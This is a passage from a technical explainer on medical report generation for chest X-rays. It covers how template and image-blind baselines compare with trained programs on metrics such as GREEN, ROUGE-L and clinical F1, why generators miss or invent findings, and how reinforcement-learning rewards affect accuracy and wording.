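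Instead of counting shared words, they used a language model to list the findings in both reports and count the clinically significant errors. These are some of the results per report, over 2,347 MIMIC-CXR examinations:

| Report | Missed or contradicted findings | Unsupported or misstated claims | All significant errors | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-2 3B | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 | 0.277 |
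| MAIRA-2 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 2.28 | 0.292 |
| Normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 | 0.208 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 1.78 | 0.84 | 2.62 | 0.161 |
| RGRG | 1.75 | 1.01 | 2.76 | 0.214 |
| Empty report | 2.86 | 0.00 | 2.86 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 | 0.134 |

Only three of the ten programs beat the template here: CheXagent-2 3B, MAIRA-2 and CheXOne, which left 2.27 errors. MedGemma 27B, a large general medical model, did worse than a blank report.

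The template is hard to beat because it never invents an abnormality. It misses nearly everything that is wrong with the patient, but its only false claims are that something is normal when it is not. To do better, a program has to report abnormalities and risk getting some wrong. RGRG missed or contradicted 0.73 fewer findings per report than the template but made 0.96 more unsupported or misstated claims, a net increase of 0.23 errors per report.

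The template also does better than an empty report, because some normal findings need to be stated. If a doctor ordered the X-ray to rule out a pneumothorax, leaving out "no pneumothorax" can count as a significant error.

RGRG ranks below the template when unsupported claims and missed findings count equally. It would rank above the template if an unsupported claim counted for less than about three-quarters of a missed finding. That weighting would be reasonable where a radiologist checks every draft and can delete a false claim more easily than notice an omission. Some unsupported claims may also be real findings that the reference report left out.

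On IU X-ray, no program was statistically better than the template. The reference reports there contain only 0.65 significant findings on average, so a report that describes a normal X-ray is usually close to correct, and the template averaged 0.38 errors per report. Three programs beat the template on CheXpert Plus, but that test had only 62 examinations. Across the three datasets, programs beat the template in 6 of the 30 comparisons.

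ROUGE-L is a poor measure of diagnostic accuracy. On MIMIC-CXR, the template scored higher on ROUGE-L than MedGemma 1.5 4B, even though it correctly reported only 13% of the significant findings and MedGemma reported 38%. The mismatch was greater on CTRG-Chest, a set of chest CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images), where the normal template ranked first of 11 on ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 but last on F1 computed from CheXbert labels.

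### Can an image-blind report fool clinical F1?

A template report describing a normal X-ray does badly on clinical F1. It reports no disease, so it has no true positives in any abnormal class and its F1 is zero in all of them. It can score above zero only on "No Finding", a label that few patients in the MIMIC-CXR test set have.

A fixed report would do much better if it gave every patient a support device, a pleural effusion, a lung opacity, atelectasis and an enlarged heart. At the class frequencies that Johnson and colleagues found in MIMIC-CXR, it would average 1.11 true positives, 3.89 false positives and 0.69 false negatives per report. Its micro F1 over the 14 classes would be about 0.33, close to the 0.323 that Muñiz-De-León and colleagues reported for their small model. Its macro F1 would be only about 0.13, compared with 0.219 for the model, because it would score zero on the other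 nine classes.

This calculation is rough, since the frequencies come from the whole collection rather than the test set, but it does mean that a micro F1 of 0.3 is not impressive on its own. It does not mean that the small model ignores its images, and the macro scores suggest that it uses them.

It is even easier to get a high accuracy score without using the image. Babar and colleagues chose a fixed MIMIC-CXR report for its accuracy over the 14 classes, and it scored 0.871. The best program in their comparison, which Liu and colleagues had trained specifically for clinical accuracy, scored 0.868.

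Papers should therefore print the program's score next to that of a report produced without the image, computed on the same test set with the same software. A BLEU-4 of 0.17 on IU X-ray is only a small improvement when a constant text gets 0.165. The obvious baseline for fluency scores is a report describing a normal chest X-ray, and for clinical F1 a fixed list of the most common findings.

### Do current programs ignore the image?

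Text written without the image can score well, so a high score is weak evidence that a program used the image, though programs with similar scores don't necessarily ignore it. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXagent-2 3B correctly reported 49% of the significant findings, and 54% of the significant findings it stated were correct. A report that was the same for every patient could match that 49% only by listing many diseases, most of which would be wrong.

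Changing the image tests this more directly. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*, tested their report generator CheXLoc by removing the image, masking only the diseased area, or masking everything around it. The generated reports were sensitive to both the whole image and the diseased area.

Using the image is a matter of degree, though. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a test with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR images, such as whether a given finding is present. One model answered yes whatever the image showed. Another changed its answers when the image changed, but not in line with the correct label. Four systems did use the image, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the researchers swapped in an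 X-ray with the opposite label. A medical model that received only the question got 55.3% right, a higher score than two of the systems that received the X-ray. These proportions may not carry over to report generators, because answering a question that already names the finding is a different task from writing a report.

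## Why do generators miss findings and invent them?

A program can use the X-ray and still leave out most of what is wrong with the patient. In an example from *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (2026), the radiologist described a calcified aorta, a blunted angle at the base of the right lung and a vertebra that had collapsed into a wedge. The baseline program wrote that the lungs were clear, that there was no effusion or pneumothorax, and that the outline of the heart was unremarkable. Almost everything it wrote was right, since the radiologist had said much the same, but it omitted all three abnormalities. For another patient, whose lungs the radiologist called clear, the same program reported low lung volumes.

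### How many of each error?

Wang and colleagues counted both errors with GREEN, a metric in which a language model compares the two reports and lists clinically significant mistakes. These are the averages per report for five published programs:

| Program | Missed, MIMIC-CXR | Invented, MIMIC-CXR | Missed, CheXpert Plus | Invented, CheXpert Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen (2020) | 3.09 | 1.31 | 3.64 | 1.24 |
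| R2GenCMN (2021) | 2.96 | 1.38 | 3.34 | 1.51 |
| CvT2DistilGPT2 (2023) | 2.88 | 1.15 | 3.29 | 1.82 |
| R2GenCSR (2026) | 2.26 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| AM-MRG (2026) | 2.22 | 1.64 | 2.08 | 1.94 |

Every program missed more findings than it invented, but the gap between the two has narrowed. On MIMIC-CXR, AM-MRG missed 0.87 fewer findings per report than R2Gen and invented 0.33 more. For each finding that matched the reference, R2Gen invented 0.73 and AM-MRG invented 0.78. AM-MRG therefore catches more findings than R2Gen, but the findings it reports are no more likely to be correct.

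The counts are approximate. Missed and matched findings add up to 4.9 per report for R2Gen and 4.3 for AM-MRG, although the reference reports should be the same for both.

### The training loss

A program learns by lowering its loss, a number that measures how improbable it found the radiologist's words. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the product in the first section, which turns the product into a sum with one term per word:

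loss = − [log p(y₁ | image) + log p(y₂ | y₁, image) + … + log p(y_T | y₁, … , y_T₋₁, image)]

Suppose a report has 60 words, and only the three words "small left effusion" carry the abnormality. They supply 5% of the terms. Their share of the loss is larger, because a word that the program finds improbable adds more. Say that the program gives each of the ordinary words a probability of 0.6 and each of the three a probability of 0.1:

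| Words | Probability of each | Loss per word | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 ordinary words | 0.6 | 0.51 | 29.1 |
| 3 words for the effusion | 0.1 | 2.30 | 6.9 |

The three words account for 19% of the loss. If the program learned to detect the effusion and raised each word's probability to 0.5, the loss would fall by 4.8. It would fall just as much if the program instead raised the probability of each ordinary word from 0.60 to 0.65.

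Most reports don't describe an effusion. If one in ten does, learning to detect effusions lowers the average loss per report by only 0.48. The program could get the same reduction by raising the probability of ordinary words from 0.600 to 0.605, perhaps by learning when a hospital's radiologists write "unremarkable" rather than "normal".

Most of the text in the real collections describes normal findings. Pino and colleagues report that about 76% of sentences in IU X-ray describe no abnormality. Liu and colleagues found that 16.7% of the disease labels were positive in their version of MIMIC-CXR, and only 5.4% in IU X-ray. Because the test patients in MIMIC-CXR are sicker than the training patients, a program that has learned how often training reports are normal will also predict too many normal reports in the test set.

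The loss is still sound in principle, because a program can reach the lowest possible loss only by giving every word its true probability for that image, which requires detecting disease. But a rare finding contributes little to the loss, so a program with limited data and training time can lower its loss faster by learning phrasing.

### Choosing the most probable text

Even a program with perfectly accurate probabilities would miss findings, because of how it turns probabilities into text. Suppose that 100 patients have a faint haze at the base of the left lung, and that the program correctly gives each a 30% chance of an effusion. Thirty of them have one. The program can choose between "there is a small left effusion" and "there is no effusion" in different ways:

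| Rule | Correctly reported | Missed | Invented | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the more probable sentence | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Report an effusion at random, 30% of the time | 9 | 21 | 21 | 0.30 |
| Always report an effusion | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0.46 |

Most report generators search for the most probable text, so they follow something close to the first rule and miss all 30 effusions. That rule makes the fewest total errors, and it is the right one if missing an effusion is as bad as inventing one. If missing one is more than about 2.3 times as bad (70/30), the program should report an effusion every time. The usual search cannot take this difference into account. A radiologist could also write "possible small effusion".

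The problem grows with the number of uncertain findings. If a patient has a 30% chance of each of five independent findings, the chance that all five are absent is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Every other combination is less probable. For example, the chance of one particular finding and no others is only 7%. The most probable report is therefore entirely normal, and it is wrong for 83% of such patients.

A program can omit a finding even when it assigns that finding a high probability. For example, it might give an effusion a 60% chance but split this among three wordings, with 25% for "small left pleural effusion", 20% for "blunting of the left costophrenic angle" and 15% for "fluid at the left base". If the entire remaining 40% goes to "no pleural effusion", that is the most probable sentence. Normal findings have an advantage because radiologists describe them in fewer ways, as Tanida and colleagues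 observed.

Results from Liu and colleagues fit this account. They compared programs that search for probable text with the nearest-neighbour method, which copies a similar patient's report, including any rare findings. On MIMIC-CXR, copying had a micro recall of 0.400, against 0.355 for TieNet and 0.276 for Show and Tell, an image-captioning program. Copying also invented more findings, with a micro precision of 0.383 against 0.473 for TieNet. Show and Tell and TieNet both had a precision of zero for fractures, although the test data had 2,617 positive cases. Liu and colleagues attribute the low recall to programs producing common words at the expense of rare combinations. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching for probable text, because the methods also process the image differently.

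### What the image cannot show

What radiologists know from earlier X-rays, the patient's history and phone calls from the ward also gets into the reports from which programs learn.

In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR reports for 18 words that can refer to an earlier examination, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", and found at least one in 76.3% of them. This overestimates how many reports refer to an earlier examination, because the most frequent word, "change", also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine". Using a different keyword search, Nguyen and colleagues found mentions of an earlier study in 52.6% of the training reports and medical recommendations, which can depend on the patient's other conditions, in 10.5%. Some reports probably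 contained both.

A program that receives only the new image still lowers its loss by writing "unchanged" about as often as radiologists do, so it learns to do that. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes programs that compare the image with an earlier study that does not exist. Liu and colleagues' program processes each image in isolation, yet one of its printed reports begins by comparing the image with "the previous radiograph" and finding no relevant change. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) states that 43.0% of the reports generated by its program, RadTex, referred to earlier examinations that the program had not received.

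Clinical F1 does not score these comparisons, but they can mislead a doctor. "Unchanged" suggests, without any basis here, that a patient is not getting worse.

One remedy is to clean the training reports. RadTex deleted every sentence that referred to an earlier examination and retrained the model. Invented references to earlier examinations fell by 99.8%, but clinical F1 also fell by 4.0%, probably because a sentence such as "the left effusion is unchanged" also reports an effusion, and deleting the sentence removes that finding.

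Ramesh and colleagues removed single words instead. They edited 103 reports by hand and used them to train a language model that marks each word as "keep" or "remove". This cut the number of keywords in the collection from 259,376 to 82,074. It also left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", where the model had removed "are unchanged". "Heart size is stable" doesn't tell the reader whether the heart is large, so the radiologist and two medical students who prepared the test reports had to replace such phrases with a description of the heart's current state.

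Ramesh and colleagues then retrained CXR-RePaiR, a program that selects existing sentences to fit the image. In the program's best setting, its BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, rose only from 0.229 to 0.235. Even this small gain came on a test that favoured the retrained program, because the reference reports no longer mentioned earlier examinations either.

Nguyen and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reports according to rules. "New large right pneumothorax" became "Large right pneumothorax", and "Resolved opacities in the left mid lung" became "No opacities in the left mid lung". They trained one program on the original reports and another on the cleaned ones, and gave both programs the reason for the examination. Cleaning reduced the share of generated reports with content that the program could not have known from 32.2% to 18.5%. This kind of cleaning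 did not reduce accuracy, since F1 over five common classes rose from 0.404 to 0.427. But the cleaning was far from complete. One of their examples of a cleaned sentence, "There are slightly improved lung volumes", still makes a comparison.

The other remedy is to give the program the information the radiologist had. MAIRA-2 receives the previous frontal image and more of the text that accompanied the request. *PriorRG* (2025) describes a program that also uses the most recent earlier image, along with symptoms and medical history, but notes that most existing methods still work from single images. With the earlier X-ray as input, the program can at least base a statement such as "the effusion has grown" on a comparison of the patient's images.

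More input can also introduce new errors. When Nguyen and colleagues added the reason for the examination to the input of a program trained on cleaned reports, the share of reports with unsupported content rose from 12.8% to 18.5%. Some of the stated reasons mention earlier studies or procedures, which the program probably repeated. *CCD* (2025) studies the same problem in medical vision-language models, which can report false findings because the clinical notes in the prompt are irrelevant or wrong.

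Training on reference reports can also lead a program to omit findings. Muñiz-De-León and colleagues point out that a radiologist may leave out a visible finding because the patient's history makes it clinically irrelevant. A program trained on that image and report learns not to mention the finding.

### Findings that usually occur together

In the sample that Ramesh and colleagues print, the radiologist described a slightly enlarged heart and a pneumonia at the base of the right lung. The report from M² Trans, a program that writes word by word, also included a mildly enlarged heart. But it added "mild pulmonary edema", which the radiologist had not mentioned, and stated that there was no focal consolidation.

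*CWCD* (Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) uses cardiomegaly and edema to explain how a language prior, a model's estimate of what a report will contain based on the words alone, can produce an invented finding. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and fluid in the lungs (edema), so the two frequently appear together in the training reports. Once the model has written "cardiomegaly", that word alone makes "edema" more probable. Pleural effusion and atelectasis are another such pair, because fluid around a lung can compress it.

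Radiologists use these associations too, but relying on them becomes a mistake when the image provides stronger evidence against them. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain combination of findings also have edema, and the lungs' appearance on this image is ten times as likely in a patient without edema as in one with it. The odds of edema are then 1.5 × 0.1, or 0.15, a probability of 13%. A program that weighs the image correctly writes "no edema", but one that barely uses the image at that point keeps the probability near 60% and writes "edema".

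There is some evidence that programs use the image less as the report gets longer. Srivastava and colleagues examined attention in LLaVA-Rad, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier word or image patch contributes to the next word. In each layer, they took the highest weight that any attention unit put on the image, then averaged these weights over the layers. For 100 random MIMIC-CXR images, this average fell steadily as the model wrote the report, while the corresponding average for text rose.

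The measurement is only weak evidence. Attention weights must sum to one, so some of the decline might come from spreading them over more words. Even a small weight can also determine the choice between "no" and "a". In *Rethinking Radiology Report Generation*, Cheng and Subramanian (2026) ran a controlled experiment on the same question and found that a model's reliance on the image declined systematically as the amount of text increased. They suspect that training on radiologists' flowing narratives encourages the model to predict each sentence from the ones before it.

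Sentence order can turn one error into several. Liu and colleagues observed that their program followed the order in which radiologists write, from general remarks to abnormal and then normal findings. If a program writes "the lungs are clear" early on, a later sentence about a collapsed lung becomes unlikely, so the same mechanism that invents edema can also suppress a real finding. During training, the program always predicts the next word from the radiologist's preceding words. When it writes a report itself, it predicts from its own words, which may be wrong, a situation that its training did not include. Ramesh and colleagues cite earlier work by Miura and colleagues that attributes both invented and overlooked conditions to this mismatch.

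### Subtracting the language prior

If the language prior causes inventions, reducing its influence should prevent them. Contrastive decoding tries to do this while the program writes. Srivastava and colleagues run their program twice for each word, once with the full X-ray and once with the relevant region blacked out. They then choose the word with the highest value of:

2 × log p(word | full image) − log p(word | masked image)

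This is the same as ranking words by the square of the first probability divided by the second. Suppose the choice is between reporting and denying edema:

| Option | Probability with the full image | Probability with the masked image | Square of the first ÷ the second | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 27% |
| No edema | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 73% |

Ordinary decoding reports edema, but contrastive decoding reports its absence because the program gave edema an even higher probability when the region was hidden. With this formula alone, a nonsensical word with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0001 would score 4, higher than either option, so the program first discards words whose probability with the full image is too low.

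Srivastava and colleagues combined this with a second change, writing the report in eight separate parts (heart, pleura, devices and so on) so that the words in one part can't influence another. They scored the versions on 912 MIMIC-CXR images, with F1 over 55 detailed labels instead of the usual 14. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
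| LLaVA-Rad | 4.74 | 30.45 | 62.12 |
| With contrastive decoding | 5.13 | 31.62 | 59.98 |
| In eight parts | 6.46 | 32.91 | 62.57 |
| In eight parts, with contrastive decoding | 6.60 | 33.27 | 62.51 |

Contrastive decoding is meant to make the program use the image, but on its own it raised both fluency scores and lowered clinical F1. The full method barely changed F1 compared with LLaVA-Rad, but precision rose from 65.48 to 68.59 and recall fell from 63.38 to 61.08, so the reports contained fewer invented findings and omitted more real ones.

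The MIMIC-CXR test also relied on masks made from radiologists' eye movements and hand-drawn outlines, which a hospital would not have. On IU X-ray, where software chose the regions, clinical F1 rose from 79.84 to 83.79, again because precision increased, while recall fell slightly. The language prior therefore seems to explain some of the invented findings, but subtracting it does not recover the missed ones.

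### Did the program fail to see the finding, or fail to write it?

Some findings are hard to see. Wang and colleagues shrink each X-ray to 192 by 192 pixels in the first stage of training and to 224 by 224 in the second. If the image covers 40 cm, each pixel is about 2 mm wide. A PICC line, a thin catheter that runs from the arm to a large vein near the heart, is narrower than that. If shrinking the image removes the line, changing the loss or decoding rule cannot recover it.

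The finished report usually doesn't show whether an error came from image processing or text generation. RadTex's precision for a finding rises with how often the finding occurs in the training data, but this doesn't separate the two causes, because a rare disease gives the program both fewer images and fewer sentences to learn from. A clinician who read reports for Liu and colleagues provided a more useful clue. TieNet tended to mention nasogastric tubes, while Liu and colleagues' program tended to mention tracheostomy or endotracheal tubes, and both had trouble identifying chest tubes and PICC lines. Since the programs tended to mention different tubes for the same patients, the problem looks more like one of text generation than of image processing.

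One way to separate the faults is to look for the finding inside the model. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) does this for chest CT scans. In one case, a readout of the model's internal state was positive for medical material, calcified arteries and a lung nodule. The reference report included all three, but the generated report omitted them. The image side of the model had evidently detected something that did not make it into the text.

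That case doesn't necessarily show a separate language fault. The readout has its own threshold for calling a finding positive, so it could flag a nodule that has a 30% chance of being present, while the generator writes "no nodule" because that is more likely. The readout also flagged emphysema and a hiatal hernia, neither of which was in the reference labels.

The same work tests the language side by changing its input. One version of the model answers yes or no for each finding before it writes the report. For a patient without a nodule, the researchers changed the answer to yes and left the scan alone. The report then affirmed a nodule, with a mild qualifier, so at that stage the text followed the answer even though the image did not support it.

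Nguyen and colleagues' program separates detecting abnormalities from writing about them. An image classifier lists the abnormalities, and a language model writes the report from that list and the reason for the examination. When a report omits a finding, checking the list shows whether the classifier missed it or the language model dropped it. They found that the language model does drop some findings, but they regard the classifier as what limits the program's accuracy on abnormal findings.

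A generator can report a finding correctly without detecting it in the image. *AR-RRG* (2026) shows an intensive-care patient with a breathing tube, a stomach tube, a neck catheter and a patch of abnormal lung at the top right. The image-only baseline described abnormalities throughout both lungs and missed all three devices. Adding a detector corrected the location of the lung abnormality, but the program now wrote "no support devices", because such detectors often don't cover devices. The final version reported the devices by inferring them from similar patients' reports. The inference was correct for this patient, but it could also lead the program to report devices in a patient who has none.

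## Does training for clinical accuracy make the language worse?

Ordinary training makes the radiologist's words more probable, and a program can do much of this by learning phrasing. Several teams have therefore added a training step that rewards reports for getting the diseases right. The effect on wording depends mostly on what else is rewarded. In one experiment, a clinical reward on its own more than halved a fluency score. When combined with some measure of wording, clinical rewards have usually done little harm to the language. In two recent experiments, rewarding only the words shared with the radiologist's report also raised clinical F1.

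### Rewarding a whole report

With the ordinary loss, a computer can calculate how a small change in each of the program's internal numbers would change the loss, and adjust the numbers to reduce it. That doesn't work for CIDEr or disease labels, because they depend on the finished text, which either contains a word such as "no" or doesn't. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. The program writes a report and receives a reward, a single number for the whole text, and training then makes that report more or less probable depending on the reward.

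A reward of 0.9 means little by itself, so the method needs something to compare it with. In 2019 Liu and colleagues used self-critical sequence training, which other researchers had developed for image captions. The program writes two reports for each X-ray. For one it draws each word at random according to its probabilities, and for the other it always takes the most probable word. With r as the reward, the loss is:

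loss = − average of [r(random report) − r(most-probable-word report)]

Liu and colleagues used CIDEr-D as the reward, r. Suppose the random report scores 1.2 and the other report scores 0.9. The difference is +0.3, so training raises the probability of every word in the random report. If the random report had scored 0.6, training would have lowered the probability of every word in it.

This method is imprecise. If a random report correctly adds "small left effusion" and wrongly adds "mild edema", training makes both phrases more likely or both less likely. The good phrases separate from the bad ones only over many reports, which is one reason to start from a program that already writes passable reports. Liu and colleagues ran 64 passes of ordinary training over the data before 64 passes of reinforcement learning.

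### The Clinically Coherent Reward

CIDEr can go up when a report names the right disease and gets its presence wrong, so Liu and colleagues added a second reward based on the CheXpert labeler. They called it the Clinically Coherent Reward (CCR). For each class, let p₊ be the probability that the patient has the finding, given the label that the labeler assigned to a report, and let p₋ be 1 − p₊. Then:

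r_CCR = sum over classes of [p₊(generated) × p₊(reference) + p₋(generated) × p₋(reference)]

They set p₊ to 1 for a positive label, 0 for a negative or blank label and 0.5 for an uncertain one. The formula then comes down to a few cases:

| Labels in the two reports | Reward for the class |
|---|---|
| Both positive | 1 |
| Both negative or blank | 1 |
| One positive, the other negative or blank | 0 |
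| At least one uncertain | 0.5 |

The reward gives a correct "no" as many points as a correct "yes". Apart from the uncertain labels, it counts agreements, so it is equivalent to accuracy. In the made-up case from the section on scores, candidate A denied both the enlarged heart and the fluid, but it would still get 11 out of 13 points over the twelve kinds of finding plus Support Devices.

For the comparison value, CCR uses a running average of past rewards, kept separately for each class. The full program minimises a weighted sum:

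total loss = loss from CIDEr + λ × loss from CCR

Liu and colleagues set λ to 10 to bring the two rewards to a similar scale.

### One program, three rewards

They then trained the same program with the CIDEr reward only, the clinical reward only, and both. These are the results on MIMIC-CXR:

| Reward | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr only | 1.153 | 0.104 | 0.307 | 0.834 |
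| Clinical only | 0.956 | 0.094 | 0.284 | 0.868 |
| Both | 1.046 | 0.103 | 0.306 | 0.867 |
| None (always answer "no disease") | – | – | – | 0.828 |

Training for clinical accuracy lowers the language scores, but less so when the program is also rewarded for CIDEr. The program trained on CIDEr alone has the highest CIDEr score but is barely more accurate than answering "no disease" for everyone. Training on the clinical reward alone raises accuracy by 0.034 and lowers CIDEr by 17%. With both rewards, the program keeps nearly all of that accuracy, and its BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L scores almost return to their levels under CIDEr alone. Only CIDEr remains noticeably lower, by 9%.

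But the table has no row for the clinical program before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether its CIDEr score fell from what it was after ordinary training. As expected, it scores lower on CIDEr than a program trained specifically to raise CIDEr. Its score of 0.956 is close to the 0.967 of Show, Attend and Tell, which had no clinical reward.

IU X-ray gives a much starker result:

| Reward | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Accuracy |
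|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr only | 1.490 | 0.115 | 0.359 | 0.916 |
| Clinical only | 0.707 | 0.036 | 0.244 | 0.917 |
| Both | 1.424 | 0.113 | 0.354 | 0.918 |

In this collection, training with the clinical reward alone raised accuracy by 0.001 and lowered CIDEr below 0.747, the score of Noise-RNN, which never sees an image. Positive labels are so rare that a program that reports every finding as absent already reaches an accuracy of 0.911, which left very little to gain.

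The formula may also explain why the language scores fell. Every report with the same labels earns the same clinical reward, however it is written, so once the program gets the labels about right, its wording can drift from the radiologist's. Adding CIDEr back rewards wording closer to the radiologist's. Nobody asked readers whether the drifted reports were harder to read, so the scores show only that those reports shared fewer words with the references.

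### Accuracy rose while F1 fell

Liu and colleagues published precision and recall but not F1, so the F1 scores below are calculated from their micro-averaged figures. The last two columns give the errors per 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, which are also calculated using the number of positive labels in their test set.

| Program | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 | Missed positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
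| CIDEr reward only | 0.419 | 0.360 | 0.387 | 91 | 71 |
| Clinical reward only | 0.634 | 0.227 | 0.334 | 110 | 19 |
| Both rewards | 0.586 | 0.237 | 0.338 | 109 | 24 |
| Copy the nearest training report | 0.383 | 0.400 | 0.391 | 85 | 92 |
| TieNet | 0.473 | 0.355 | 0.406 | 92 | 56 |

The clinical reward made the program worse at reporting disease, at least by F1. Per 1,000 decisions, it produced 52 fewer false positives but missed 19 more true ones, a net reduction of 33 errors that raised its accuracy. F1 still fell because it excludes true negatives, so losing more than a third of the true positives outweighed the drop in false ones. The full program, which uses two rewards, scores below a method that copies another patient's report.

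The trade-off in the ablation is partly an artefact of the choice of clinical score. The CIDEr-only program produces better language, and its clinical results are worse when measured by accuracy but better when measured by micro F1.

The reward itself explains the loss of recall. Suppose the program assigns a finding probability p. The average reward is p for reporting the finding and 1 − p for denying it, so reporting is better only when the finding is more likely than not. Reporting can raise F1 at lower probabilities. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of positive labels in the generated and reference reports combined. Reporting one more finding adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 whenever p is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.39, the threshold is about 20%. A program that maximizes the clinical reward will therefore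 deny every finding with a probability between about 20% and 50%.

Liu and colleagues noticed the poor recall and attributed it to the reward. They suggested training on other targets, such as recall at a fixed precision, depending on how the program will be used. A screening program should miss as little as possible, but precision may matter more in intensive care, where doctors order an X-ray because they already suspect something.

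A clinician who read a sample of reports from the two programs found that the one trained with both rewards tended to get effusions, atelectasis and enlarged hearts right, while TieNet missed some of these. Neither program described most of the findings well in abnormal cases, and the sample was too small to show which was better.

### Training through the labeler

In 2020, Lovelace and Mortazavi pointed out the fall in F1 and tried a different method. They made the labeling step differentiable, so that the program could learn from its disease labels the same way it learns from words, instead of being rewarded for finished reports.

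This took two changes. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the rule-based CheXpert labeler, and it reproduced the labeler's output with a micro F1 of 0.981. They also replaced the choice of a single word at each step with a weighted blend of words. The program adds random noise to its log-probabilities to produce the blend, in which one word usually dominates, and a setting called the temperature controls how close the blend comes to a single word. A small change in the program's parameters then changes the blend slightly, which changes the labels slightly, so the calculation can trace a missed effusion back to the words that should have mentioned it.

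They first trained a Transformer in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it on the sum of the ordinary loss and a weighted clinical loss. The scores on MIMIC-CXR were:

| Score | Before clinical fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.318 | 0.316 |
| METEOR | 0.157 | 0.159 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.144 | 0.146 |
| Precision (micro) | 0.461 | 0.475 |
| Recall (micro) | 0.350 | 0.361 |
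| Micro F1 | 0.398 | 0.411 |
| Macro F1 | 0.214 | 0.228 |

Precision and recall both went up, and the fluency scores hardly moved. The 2019 experiment lacked this before-and-after comparison, which shows no loss of fluency. The gain in accuracy is small but statistically significant, and some of it could come from the extra training itself. Replacing the older recurrent design with a Transformer had helped much more. Before any clinical training, the Transformer scored 0.051 higher on micro F1 and 0.010 higher on BLEU-4 than the best recurrent program.

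Lovelace and Mortazavi kept the word-by-word loss throughout, calculated a correction for each word instead of giving a whole randomly sampled report one reward, and replaced the count of agreements with a loss that penalises a wrong label more when the model gives it a higher probability. It is hard to say which of these differences from Liu and colleagues' method preserved recall.

Miura and colleagues returned to reinforcement learning in 2021 with rewards that don't depend on a fixed list of classes. One reward compares the medical terms in the two reports. Used alone, it would favour candidate A, because that report mentions the heart, the effusion and the pneumothorax, as the radiologist's does. The other reward therefore uses an entailment model, a program that predicts whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. A matching term doesn't count if its sentence contradicts the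 reference, so "there is no left pleural effusion" would get no credit for the word "effusion".

### Four rewards for one recent model

Most of the current work uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The program writes several reports for the same X-ray, and each report's advantage is:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If four reports receive rewards of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20, their advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the fourth report more likely and the first two less likely. Most versions include a penalty for moving too far from the starting program.

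In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the 2019 one, using GRPO to train one vision-language model, RadVLM, with four different rewards. GLEU, a relative of BLEU, counts only shared words, while BERTScore compares meanings. RadGraph F1 compares the findings and body parts in the generated and reference reports, and the links between them. RadCliQ combines BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and agreement on the 14 classes. The test reports came from MIMIC-CXR and did not mention earlier studies.

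| Reward | ROUGE-L | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.260 | 0.490 | 0.305 | 207 |
| GLEU | 0.298 | 0.560 | 0.351 | 209 |
| BERTScore | 0.290 | 0.565 | 0.351 | 206 |
| RadCliQ | 0.299 | 0.570 | 0.334 | 171 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.228 | 0.341 | 0.184 | 93 |

With three of the four rewards, ROUGE-L and clinical F1 rose together. The GLEU result is the most surprising, because GLEU contains no medical knowledge, yet it raised micro F1 almost as much as RadCliQ did, and macro F1 more. RadGraph F1, a clinical reward, did the most damage. It cut the reports to less than half their length and lowered every score except RadGraph F1 itself, which rose from 0.190 to 0.201. Even on that score, the RadCliQ reward did better, reaching 0.258.

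They also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen3-VL, a general model that had not been fine-tuned on their chest X-ray data. ROUGE-L rose from 0.140 to 0.247 and micro F1 from 0.353 to 0.474. Macro F1 rose only from 0.204 to 0.223, so the gain in micro F1 came mainly from the common classes.

### A reward for shared words alone

Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, went further and chose BLEU-4 as their only reward. Their program starts from another general vision-language model and goes through two stages of ordinary training before reinforcement learning. They compared the BLEU-4 reward with RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR:

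| Reward | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Precision | Recall | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.118 | 0.277 | 0.156 | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 0.281 | 0.165 | 0.529 | 0.440 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.506 |

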